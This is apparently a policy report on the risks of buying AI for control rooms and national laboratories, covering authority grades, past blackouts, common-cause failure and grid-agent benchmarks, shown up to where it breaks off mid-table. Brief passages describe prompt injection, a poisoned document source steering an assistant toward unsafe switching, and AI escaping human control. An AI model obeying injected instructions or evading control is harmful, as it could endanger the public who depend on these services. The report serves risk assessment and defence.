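# AI that controls critical infrastructure or automates research inside government: the risks of buying it and the assurance it needs

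## What is a government buying when it buys AI for infrastructure or research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps run some of the equipment behind public services such as electricity, water and transport, and it plans and carries out some experiments in state laboratories. Governments pay for much of both. An agency might buy a program that forecasts when a dam's generator will fail, or an assistant that drafts instructions for a control room. A laboratory might buy software that decides which chemical mixture a robot should try next. Unlike the output of an office chatbot, the output of these systems can move physical things, and a great many people may depend on those things.

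In 2001 the US Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), that definition still stands, and federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors.

### The equipment and its levels

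Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as breakers, valves and signals. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it broadly as any programmable system or device that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do. This includes a building's fire controls as well as a power station's turbine controls.

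Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0, the devices that touch the physical process, to level 5, the business network. The table uses the example of an electrical substation, where high-voltage lines meet and transformers change the voltage. It lists typical substation equipment beside the AI uses in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies. Utilities draw the boundaries between levels somewhat differently, so the fit is approximate.

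| Purdue level | At or around a substation | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Current and voltage sensors; the breaker that disconnects a line | A source of training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Protective relays; remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's screen and the supervisory software behind it | Early warning of equipment trouble |
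| 3: site-wide supervision | The regional control room; the database of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Maintenance planning, purchasing, accounts | Language models and agents for office workflow; analysis of exported data |

Suppose a tree falls against a power line. Sensors at level 0 detect the current surge, and a relay at level 1 opens the breaker within a fraction of a second, before anyone knows about it. An alarm appears on the screen at level 2. At level 3, operators in the regional control room see that the line is out and work out how to reroute its power. Some days later, a planner at level 4 schedules the repair. Decisions at higher levels are slower and cover more of the grid, from a single line at the relay to a whole region in the control room.

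### Predictive models, language models and agents

The relay in that example already acts without a person, as relays did long before machine learning. It opens if the current stays above a set value for a set time, a rule that an engineer wrote and can read. CISA acknowledges that even such fixed logic counts as AI on a broad definition. Software whose behaviour comes from training data raises harder questions, because no one wrote its rule and the rule may be difficult to reconstruct.

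A predictive model learns from past measurements and returns a number or a label, such as the chance that a transformer will fail this month. CISA describes the fictional purchase of a model meant to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, with a target of 25% less downtime. The risk CISA records is that a wrong forecast leads the owner to replace equipment too early, but a missed warning could well cost more.

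Large language models take a request in ordinary language and write a reply. In a utility, they might summarise a manual or draft a work order. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The models also sometimes produce plausible but false statements. CISA judges that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

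An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the usual parts of an agent as an AI model, often a language model, together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model reads the state of the task, picks a step, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. The harm an agent can do therefore depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can only read the maintenance log can mislead someone, but the same agent can black out a street if it also has a tool that sends commands to breakers, even though the model, and quite possibly the price, is unchanged.

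According to CISA, predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from equipment at lower levels. This was the case in December 2025, but there is reason to doubt it will last. CISA also describes vendors who build AI into their devices, for example to predict changes in the grid's frequency, and it expects devices with AI that can modify control. Some of these products may not work without an internet connection. An agency that replaces an old controller may therefore get an AI model without intending to.

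### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

A system's authority is what it may do without a person's approval, and a buyer cannot infer it from the kind of AI. Authority has three grades: the system can advise, leaving people to carry out any advice they accept; it can carry out a specific action after a person approves it; or it can act without approval.

When a power line is overloaded, for example, the current heats the metal, the line expands and sags, and the operator has to reduce the flow. The operator can pay some power stations to produce less and others, elsewhere on the grid, to produce more. It can also open and close switches at substations so that the power takes a different path, which costs almost nothing, but a good combination of switches is hard to find. Twenty switches with two positions each allow about a million layouts, and forty allow about a trillion, far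 more than a control-room team can look through. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, gives the number of possible layouts as the reason why grid operators leave so much of this cheaper option unused.

Their tool, which TenneT uses on the Dutch high-voltage grid, belongs to the advisory grade. It recommends switching actions for the next day or the hours ahead, and the operators decide. What counts as a good recommendation is also a matter of judgement. In related work, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, score plans on four objectives, including the number of switching actions and the heaviest loading on any line in the worst case under the standard "N − 1" rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. The plan that does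 best on loading may need more switching than an operator would like, so the software presents plans with different trade-offs and a person picks one.

If the same software had authority to act after approval, it would prepare the sequence of switch movements, show it to the operator and send the commands itself once the operator agreed. The operator would no longer carry out each step, and would therefore have fewer chances to notice a mistake. If the software had authority to act alone, it would detect the overload, choose a new layout and move the switches, and control room staff would learn of it from the log. This arrangement is a closed loop, meaning that the system's output changes the equipment without a person in between.

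For this task, the two higher grades are still largely hypothetical. NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, found that the available switching tools were confined to test environments or limited support in the control room, and that none were integrated into the systems operators use to monitor and command the grid. It also judged the more exact calculations too slow for use within the day. However, speed problems tend to get solved, and integration is mostly engineering work. CISA advises limiting active control by AI where no human is in the loop.

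The step between grades can be small. Connecting an advisory tool to the command system, or switching off a confirmation screen, may take an afternoon and require no new contract. Three years after delivery, a system may therefore have authority that nobody reviewed when the agency bought it.

### The national laboratories

A national laboratory is a US government research site, usually government-owned and run by a contractor. The best known are the 17 laboratories behind the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a national programme to speed up science with AI. Sixteen of them are classed in federal law as federally funded research and development centers (DOE Lab Commission, 2015). The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the department staffs itself.

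The contractors include Iowa State University, which runs Ames Laboratory; UT-Battelle, a partnership that runs Oak Ridge; and, at Los Alamos, a company formed by the research organisation Battelle and two university systems (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). Contracts last up to five years but the government can renew them, and Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. In principle, the government chooses and funds the research, and the contractor decides how to do it.

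People have long disagreed about how closely the government should watch the way its contractors work. Since 2002 the Department of Energy has moved from checking individual transactions towards relying on information that the contractors' own management systems collect. Gallo reports that in 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration warned that these systems varied in maturity, and that the department needed to verify whether they could catch problems before they occurred. In the same year three think tanks complained of too much oversight, with a long chain of officials double-checking decisions that belonged to research teams. Both complaints are relevant to deciding whether to let software choose the experiments.

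In an automated laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. For example, a laboratory might search for a liquid that conducts well inside a battery. Scientists first set the goal, the permitted ingredients, and the limits on quantities and temperatures. One cycle then goes roughly as follows.

1. The software fits a predictive model to all results so far. For each untried mixture the model estimates the conductivity and how uncertain that estimate is.
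2. The software picks a small batch. Some mixtures look promising, and others it picks because testing them would teach the model most.
3. Robots measure out the ingredients, mix them and pass the samples to an instrument.
4. The instrument records the conductivity, the software adds the new figures to its data, and the next cycle begins.

The same grades of authority apply here. If a scientist reads the proposed batch and runs it by hand, the software advises. If the robots wait for her signature, the software acts after approval. If they start at once, the loop is closed, and the cycle can run all night with nobody in the building. The cycle doesn't require a language model, but the Department of Energy envisions larger systems that combine automated laboratories with simulation and with AI that mines the scientific literature.

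### Who does the buying

Some US federal agencies run infrastructure themselves and buy systems for their own control rooms. The Federal Aviation Administration directs air traffic. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation operate large dams. The Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration supply electricity and run transmission lines.

For the national laboratories, the buyer is normally the contractor. Under the Department of Energy's acquisition rule *970.4402-2 General requirements*, purchases by these contractors "are not Federal procurements" and do not fall directly under the main federal purchasing regulation, although particular laws, executive orders and contract terms may still apply. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* puts research spending at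 all 41 federally funded centers at $31.8 billion for that year, of which the Department of Energy funded $18.2 billion. These totals include salaries, equipment and all other research costs, so they indicate the scale of the contractors' operations but not how much AI they buy.

In other countries the state often owns the grid operator outright. NESO has been publicly owned since 2024, and the Dutch state owns TenneT, which runs the country's high-voltage grid. An operator can also help build what it buys. TenneT's staff developed the switching tool described above with Artelys, a French software firm, and a researcher at Delft University of Technology, so TenneT knows more about the tool than a customer buying it off the shelf would.

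American infrastructure is "mostly owned by the private sector", according to *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. A private utility that installs AI in its control room does not follow an agency's purchasing rules. The government regulates private owners instead, and GAO counted 117 cybersecurity regulations for private entities, from 37 federal agencies. Better purchasing can therefore protect only part of what the public depends on, although the government has the most direct say over that part.

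Most of these purchases will be harmless or will cause failures that a repair crew can fix. This report is about societal-scale harm, meaning harm that reaches a large part of a population, or a service it depends on, and that local repair cannot contain. The federal category of high-impact AI is broader. It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets, so it can include a wrong decision about one person. Which uses of AI in infrastructure and state research risk societal-scale harm, and what assurance should a government have before it lets them run, beyond what it would ask of any other software?

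## When can the failure of one AI system harm a whole society?

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) distinguishes harm to individuals from harm on the scale of an entire society, and counts harm to individuals as societal-scale once it is widespread enough. The related term "systemic risk" is less useful because it has two meanings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for risks that arise from the wide use of highly capable AI across society, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the risk that a general-purpose model causes large-scale harm.

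Critch and Russell use a decision tree to sort societal-scale harms from AI by who is accountable. In the first type, no unified group created the AI, so responsibility is diffuse. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes. If one group did create the AI, the type depends on whether that group expected a major impact, expected harm, or intended harm. This gives five further types: impact bigger than expected, impact worse than expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states.

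A public buyer could run into several of these. If a utility connects an advisory tool to its breakers, the tool may have a bigger impact than the utility expected. If neighbouring grid operators use programs that react to one another, those programs could produce something like the flash crash, with nobody clearly at fault. However, the tree assumes that AI has already caused societal-scale harm, so it doesn't help a buyer decide whether a particular product could cause such harm.

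Bengio and colleagues name three features of the setting that affect how bad the outcome could be if an AI system escapes human control: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can use to affect the world, and which actions it has permission to take. These features matter just as much when an AI system makes a mistake. Three large failures, none of them attributed to AI, show why a buyer should also consider time, recovery and the number of copies in use, which the list leaves out.

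### Three failures without AI

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. According to the 2004 final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 14:14. When the main server failed, the stalled software moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The technical staff did not clearly tell the operators that the alarms had stopped. For more than an hour, the operators believed the grid was working normally while three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected.

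Just before 16:06 another important line disconnected, and the failure then spread across parts of eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, and some areas waited up to four days for power. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron (about 2.4% of what was eventually lost) before that line failed could have prevented the cascade.

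The second failure, on 19 July 2024, began when the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers, crashing those that loaded it. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Each computer crashed because it had loaded the same update, not because the fault spread from another computer. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which took days.

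The third was the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel concluded that many factors had combined, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. As the voltage rose quickly, more generators disconnected. Generators on this 400-kilovolt network could switch themselves off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left too little margin above normal operation (Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*). Generators producing about 2,000 MW had disconnected within 20 seconds of the first major loss. The blackout soon cut off all demand, which was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

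The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the number of people cut off at more than 50 million, while *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, puts the number affected near 60 million. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records no significant disturbance to the European grid outside the peninsula, apart from a brief disruption in a small area of south-west France.

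Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that the grid's automatic defences activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. One of these defences, load shedding, disconnects some customers when supply falls short so that the rest keep their power. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that it failed because the problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to push voltage up, so a defence suited to supply shortages was of little use here.

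All three events clearly count as societal-scale harm, and a relay fault that blacks out one street clearly doesn't. Reasonable people will disagree about many cases in between, such as a mid-sized city going without water for two days.

### Seven factors

These events and the two risk studies suggest seven questions to ask about a purchase. The answers to three of them determine how far a failure could reach.

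The worst hazard within reach is the most serious physical harm the system could cause through the equipment it is connected to. A buyer should judge this by what that equipment can do, whatever the product is for. A program bought to schedule a waterworks' pumps has a much worse hazard within reach if it can also change the chemical dosing.

A failure can spread from one part of a system to others through a physical link, as it did in Spain through the voltage that all the generators shared, or through information. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical case in which a grid operator's AI assistant draws on a corrupted document source. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, the tired operator accepts it, and neighbouring systems come under strain. Other tools then reuse the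 same wrong information, which delays the recovery. A map of physical connections alone might not show how this failure spread.

Sharing means that many sites use the same model, supplier or update channel, as in the CrowdStrike failure. How an AI system should behave can also depend on how many copies are running. In Critch and Russell's example, a bot persuades someone to take a lunchtime walk in Central Park, which is pleasant for one person but terrible if a million copies do it at once. Similarly, one depot can safely start charging its electric buses the moment power gets cheap, but if thousands of depots run the same program, demand on the grid will jump suddenly.

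Authority, speed and the fallback determine whether anything stops the failure in time. Authority matters because people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts by itself, as Bengio and colleagues point out. But a person's approval helps little if she has only ten seconds to give it. Assessing speed therefore means comparing the time between a wrong output and serious harm with the time people need to notice the problem, understand it and act. The Ohio operators had nearly two hours, which would have been enough, but they spent much of it unaware that anything was wrong. The Spanish operators had under 90 seconds once the collapse began.

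The fallback is the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI fails. It has to work, people have to know how to use it, and it must not fail for the same reason as the AI. FirstEnergy had a backup server, but the software had already stalled when the backup took it over.

The last factor is whether people can reverse the damage, and how quickly. They reversed the damage from the flash crash, and restoring the Iberian grid took most of a day. Replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, and nobody can recall a pathogen that has escaped from a laboratory.

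A purchase deserves extra scrutiny when a failure has at least one route to large harm, through spread, sharing or a severe hazard, and there is real doubt that a person or a fallback would stop it. The harder the damage is to reverse, the less doubt a buyer should accept. Buyers shouldn't add these factors into a single score, because one route is enough. For example, a laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen can cause societal-scale harm even if no other site uses its software.

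### How sharing changes the odds

Of the seven factors, sharing is probably the easiest to overlook, because it barely affects the average number of failures. Engineers have for decades studied common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier, model or input. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, separates the cause from the coupling factor that exposes several components to that cause. In the CrowdStrike case, the faulty file was the cause and automatic distribution was the coupling factor.

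Nuclear risk analysts often use the beta-factor model, which divides a component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures of the component alone. The second covers shared events that each disable the whole group. β is the fraction of failures that are shared.

Suppose 20 control rooms each use an AI system with a 1% chance of serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, whether or not the failures are linked, because expected values add either way. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 rooms fail in the same year is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If a tenth of each system's failures are shared (β = 0.1), the chance of a shared failure that disables all 20 rooms is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

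| Control rooms | Yearly chance that all fail, if independent | Yearly chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.001 |

If control rooms share a tenth of their failures, having more than two adds almost no protection against losing them all. The chance of losing all of them at once is about 2% over a service life of 20 years. Past incidents would give little warning of this, because the chance of at least one failure somewhere in a given year is about 17%, compared with 18% if the rooms are independent. The incident records of the two arrangements would probably look alike for many years. The table also understates the advantage of independent rooms, since 20 separate failures in the same year would rarely overlap, whereas a shared event hits every room at once.

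The model makes the strong assumptions that all the control rooms are identical and that a shared event disables every one of them. In reality, a bad update might affect only the rooms that installed it that night. Other models allow for this. The alpha-factor model, for instance, separately estimates the fraction of failures that involve exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) tunes 31 failure models to the same beta factor between pairs of components. A single beta factor therefore does not determine how often a whole group fails.

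A more serious weakness is that β is hard to measure, so the value of 0.1 is only an illustration. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how often failures are shared. There is even less evidence for AI in control rooms. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail together, but they found limited evidence from deployed systems. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure.

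Buying from different suppliers should lower β, though perhaps by less than buyers hope. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), another nuclear study, states that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. For language models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three rival developers, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This correlation is not a β, and forecasting questions differ greatly from switching decisions on a power grid, but the result is a reason to doubt that models from three suppliers would fail independently.

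*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) urges caution about such findings. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. That is a fair criticism of the measurement, but if an unprecedented storm confuses every model in a region, the grid's control rooms fail together whether the models share training data or the storm is hard for any model to handle.

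When organisations share an AI system, it is also hard for any one of them to assess the shared risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a study of British finance, describes how choices that are reasonable for each firm can add up to a collective weakness, because a fault in a popular model affects all its users at once. Public agencies are in the same position. A water authority can see its own contract but may not know that neighbouring authorities bought the same product, so someone who can see what all the agencies have bought has to assess this risk.

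### Two purchases compared

An electricity agency might buy a forecaster of generator failures, like the one in CISA's example, or an AI system that carries out load shedding. Conventional load shedding uses relays that disconnect fixed blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls below set values. The AI system would decide for itself which customers to disconnect, and how many, as conditions change.

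| Factor | Maintenance forecaster | Automatic load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Advises; planners schedule the work | Acts alone |
| Speed | Days or weeks to question a forecast | Seconds or less; nobody can check first |
| Spread | Usually stops at one generator, since the grid keeps reserves | Shedding too little can let a whole region collapse |
| Sharing | One blind spot could affect a whole fleet, probably over months | One fault could act at many substations in the same second |
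| Reversibility | Repairs may take months, but other plants cover the loss | Minutes or hours if the grid survives; perhaps a day or more if it collapses |
| Worst hazard within reach | Loss of a generator | A regional blackout |
| Fallback | Routine inspections, if the agency keeps them | Fixed relays, if they remain in place and work separately |

The forecaster can waste a lot of money, but there is no obvious way for it to harm a whole society, and people have time to catch its mistakes. Its fallback, inspections, deserves the most attention, because the agency may well cut them to save money if the forecasts are good for three years. If the forecaster then missed a fault common to every generator of one type, there would be no inspections to catch it. Even so, the generators would probably fail on different days.

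The load-shedding system could cause large harm before people could stop it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the fallback. If the old relays stay in place and can act regardless of what the AI does, they may limit the damage when it sheds too little load. But they can't reconnect customers if the AI disconnects too many, so a buyer would also need a separate limit on how much the AI may disconnect.

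Conventional load shedding would get similar ratings on most of these factors, including authority and speed. The seven factors describe how bad a failure could be but not how likely it is, and likelihood is where a fixed rule that an engineer can read may differ most from a trained model. The factors also leave out benefits. The finding about Cleveland and Akron suggests that well-timed load shedding might have spared some 50 million people a blackout. A high rating is therefore a reason to ask for more proof, but not in itself a reason to refuse the product.

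### Does such a test give false precision?

A critic could fairly object that these ratings are guesses set out in a table, and that officials will soon turn them into numbers. Suppose an agency scores each of the seven factors from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores. An assessor who gives every factor a 2 gets 128, while a slightly more worried colleague who gives every factor a 4 gets 16,384. Multiplying exaggerates their disagreement, because the second score is 128 times the first and that ratio doesn't correspond to anything real. Adding the scores would reduce this exaggeration, but a good score for reversibility could then offset the lack of a fallback.

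Engineers sometimes turn judgements like these into numbers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* describes methods that estimate β by scoring qualitative features of a system, then adding or multiplying the scores. Those features are known to help prevent shared failures. Buyers of AI for control rooms don't yet have a comparable record of what helps, so they do better to explain each rating in words and note what evidence would change it.

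In the calculation with 20 control rooms, the yearly chance of losing every room depends heavily on β. It would be one in 10,000 if β were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and one in 200 if β were 0.5. That fiftyfold range is too wide to support a precise figure. But every value in it is far above 10⁻⁴⁰, so an agency should not treat 20 copies of one model as 20 separate safeguards.

An official who wants to buy a system can always write reassuring reasons for it, so a second assessor with no stake in the purchase would help. It would also help to require the agency to repeat the assessment whenever someone gives the system more authority, connects it to new equipment or removes its fallback, since any of these changes can make a harmless forecaster more like the load-shedding system.

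## How could AI in a control room cause a large failure?

### What is in use, and with what authority

Most of the control-room AI that CISA and its partner agencies described in December 2025 only gives advice. TenneT's switching tool is also advisory, and NESO found no tool of that kind connected to the systems that control Great Britain's grid.

The small trained models inside some local controllers may be an exception. CISA doesn't say how much authority these models have, but some probably already act without human approval, because such controllers often have to react faster than a person could approve an action. Each model controls a small piece of equipment, so a fault in one would normally affect only that equipment unless many sites run the same model.

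CISA's guidance names no operators, so it doesn't establish what authority AI has at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Bonneville Power Administration, the Tennessee Valley Authority or the federal dams, or would have under Idaho National Laboratory's plans for AI-assisted reactor operation. Anyone who wants to know has to ask about each system which commands the AI can send and whether a person must approve them first. Neither CISA nor NESO describes a public grid that an AI agent controls by itself. That is only weak evidence that none exists, though the grid agents described below are research prototypes.

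Official records will also omit some AI. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for systems that staff use without approval, logging or a security review, for instance to troubleshoot equipment or analyse an incident. An engineer who pastes an alarm message into a public chatbot brings a language model into the control room without anyone buying one. The chatbot only advises, but nobody has tested its advice for that equipment.

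### How a wrong output arises

A fictional grid operator uses an AI model that predicts how heavily each power line will be loaded an hour from now and recommends switching actions to relieve the lines closest to capacity. The model has authority only to advise.

The model learned from five years of measurements. If a severe heatwave occurs in about one year out of ten, there is a 59% chance that those five years contain none (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). When one arrives, air conditioners push demand to levels the model has never seen, and the hot air cools the lines less than usual. The model still makes a prediction, but it might predict 85% loading on a line that will actually reach 105%. Operators would then leave the switches as they are because 85% looks comfortable.

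A model's average accuracy does not show when its errors occur. A model that is right in 99.9% of the hours in a year is wrong in about nine of them. Those errors might hardly matter if they were scattered across the year, but they could be disastrous if they fell in consecutive hours during the worst heatwave of the decade.

Conventional grid software can also be wrong, but it calculates power flows from the laws of electricity, which still hold in a heatwave. A trained model may have only the patterns in its data, and its errors can be large and hard to predict in conditions the data doesn't cover. CISA warns that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in data and that developers need experienced operators to help capture them.

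Accuracy can also decline on ordinary days because the grid changes after the model is trained. CISA calls this drift. New data centres and rooftop solar panels might shift the flows a little each month, so that forecast errors grow too gradually for any single one to prompt an investigation. Retraining the model on recent data helps, but it also replaces a model whose behaviour the operators know with one that may be more accurate on average but less accurate on a particular line.

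Even a good model will make mistakes if its inputs are wrong. A sensor can stick at an old value, or someone can mislabel a line in the database. CISA notes that good, consistent sensor data is hard to collect from equipment spread over many sites, much of which is old and lacks standard data formats.

An attacker can produce the same effect by tampering with the data, the model or the software that runs it. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model reads a document containing instructions and follows them as though its user had given them.

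In Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical case of the corrupted document source, a tired operator does the switching, so an attacker may not need access to a single breaker. Security staff could classify parts of this event as data poisoning, supply-chain compromise or operator deception. Thapa and colleagues find such labels useful but argue that they don't explain how a local problem became a regional one. If an agency assigns each kind of attack to a different team, quite possibly nobody is watching the whole sequence.

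AI agents can also turn small errors into large ones. An agent works in a loop, and Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that errors can accumulate over the rounds and that some actions have irreversible effects. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the task, it will complete a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 61%. Real agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which raises these figures. They can also build on a mistake, making the later steps consistent with one another but wrong.

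### Why people may not catch it

Suppose the same operator buys a second model to monitor 2,000 pieces of equipment, one of which develops a real fault on a typical day. The model catches 95% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy equipment each day. The vendor could fairly call it accurate, but it will raise about 20 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 22 will be real.

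After a month, the control room has dismissed about 600 false alarms, and the next real alarm will look just like them. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead them to make further mistakes. It advises owners to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real faults. In this example, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about one alarm in three real, a far bigger improvement for operators than the change from 99% to 99.9% suggests.

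An AI system can also cause trouble by failing to raise an alarm. CISA points out that operators who rely on AI to notice problems may miss whatever it misses. The Ohio operators in 2003 had no AI, but they too assumed the grid was normal because their alarm software showed no alarms.

People may also lose the ability to do the work themselves over the years. CISA expects heavy reliance on AI to erode the manual skills that staff need when it fails. Engineers who joined the fictional operator after it bought the forecasting model may never have planned a switching sequence without AI recommendations. Nobody would notice this gap in normal operation, because the AI does the job well. The conditions most likely to make the model fail, such as an extreme heatwave, are also the ones in which planning by hand is hardest.

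Even skilled staff need time to work out what has gone wrong. CISA lists longer recovery among the likely results when a model's decisions are hard to explain. Developers offer tools that try to explain those decisions, but CISA considers it an open question whether the tools are adequate for operational technology.

### How a local error spreads

CISA also expects AI to raise the risk of cascading failure through "tighter coupling of actions". Parts of a system are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly forces a change in another, with little slack to absorb a mistake, and AI can remove that slack because it works well.

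Suppose two identical lines run side by side into a city, and each can carry 100 MW. Under the N − 1 rule, the operator sends at most 50 MW down each line, so that either can carry everything if the other fails. If software can reduce the flow within seconds of a failure, the operator may be tempted to send 70 MW down each, which gives the city 40% more power from the same wires. But when one line fails, the other has to carry 140 MW until the software acts. If the software is wrong, slow or switched off, the second line overheats or disconnects too, and the city can lose power. With only 50 MW on each line, the same software error would have cost some money but not caused a blackout.

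Coupling can also arise between operators. Two neighbouring grid operators that use the same model may both follow its recommendations to relieve overloads by pushing power towards the same cross-border line at the same time. Each recommendation would be sensible if the other operator did nothing.

On one hot evening, these problems could combine as follows.

1. Demand rises above anything in the model's training data, and the model predicts comfortable loading on a line that is about to overload.
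2. The monitoring system raises a genuine alarm about that line, but the operator has seen many false ones and dismisses it.
3. The line heats up, sags and disconnects. Its power moves to neighbouring lines, which the operator has been running close to their limits because the forecasts are usually good.
4. The grid is now in a state that the model has rarely seen, and its next recommendation makes the overload worse.
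5. The operators stop trusting the model and start planning by hand, which some of them have never done under pressure.
6. The neighbouring operator, whose copy of the model has made the same mistake, has no spare power to send.

In this scenario, the AI only gives advice. That limit removes some ways of failing, but people can still act on the AI's errors when they operate the equipment, and the grid can still come to depend on the advice being right.

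Six things have to go wrong for the evening to end in a blackout, and a good response at almost any step would probably prevent it. But the failures share causes, so multiplying their small probabilities would understate the risk. The heatwave causes several of them at once, and the years of good forecasts before it cause others, such as the thin margins and the lost skills.

Nobody has good figures for how often such a sequence would occur. CISA's guidance lists risks and advice on reducing them, but gives no frequencies or examples of outages that AI caused. Better forecasts would also prevent some overloads that human planners miss, so a fair estimate would have to subtract those. The reason for concern is that each mechanism is plausible and some, such as silent alarms and thin margins, have already contributed to blackouts that didn't involve AI.

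### Do calculation tools answer the objection to language models?

CISA says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. It is referring to physical safety, so this does not rule out using a language model to draft reports or run studies. In practice, these uses may be hard to keep separate from safety decisions. If an engineer asks an agent which outages would be most dangerous tonight and prepares only for those, the agent has influenced a safety decision.

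One of CISA's concerns is that operators will rely on an answer the model has invented. To address this, designers of grid agents let the language model plan the work and interpret the results, but leave the arithmetic to conventional simulation software. The model can't invent numbers if they all come from trusted software.

Four studies test this idea on simulated grids. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) presents a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that answers engineers' questions. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults. The other two studies, from overlapping teams, set standard tests for agents. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) covers steady conditions, and *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) covers the seconds after a disturbance. The table gives the size of each grid in buses,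 which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

| Test | Simulated setting | Language models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind: cheapest safe dispatch | Standard grids of 14 to 300 buses | GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet | All six succeeded every time on the 118-bus grid |
| Grid-Agent: clear overloads, bad voltages and disconnections | Three grids of 14 to 69 buses | GPT-4.1, 4.1 mini and 4.1 nano; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | 100% for four models; Flash-Lite 63%, 4.1 nano 44% |
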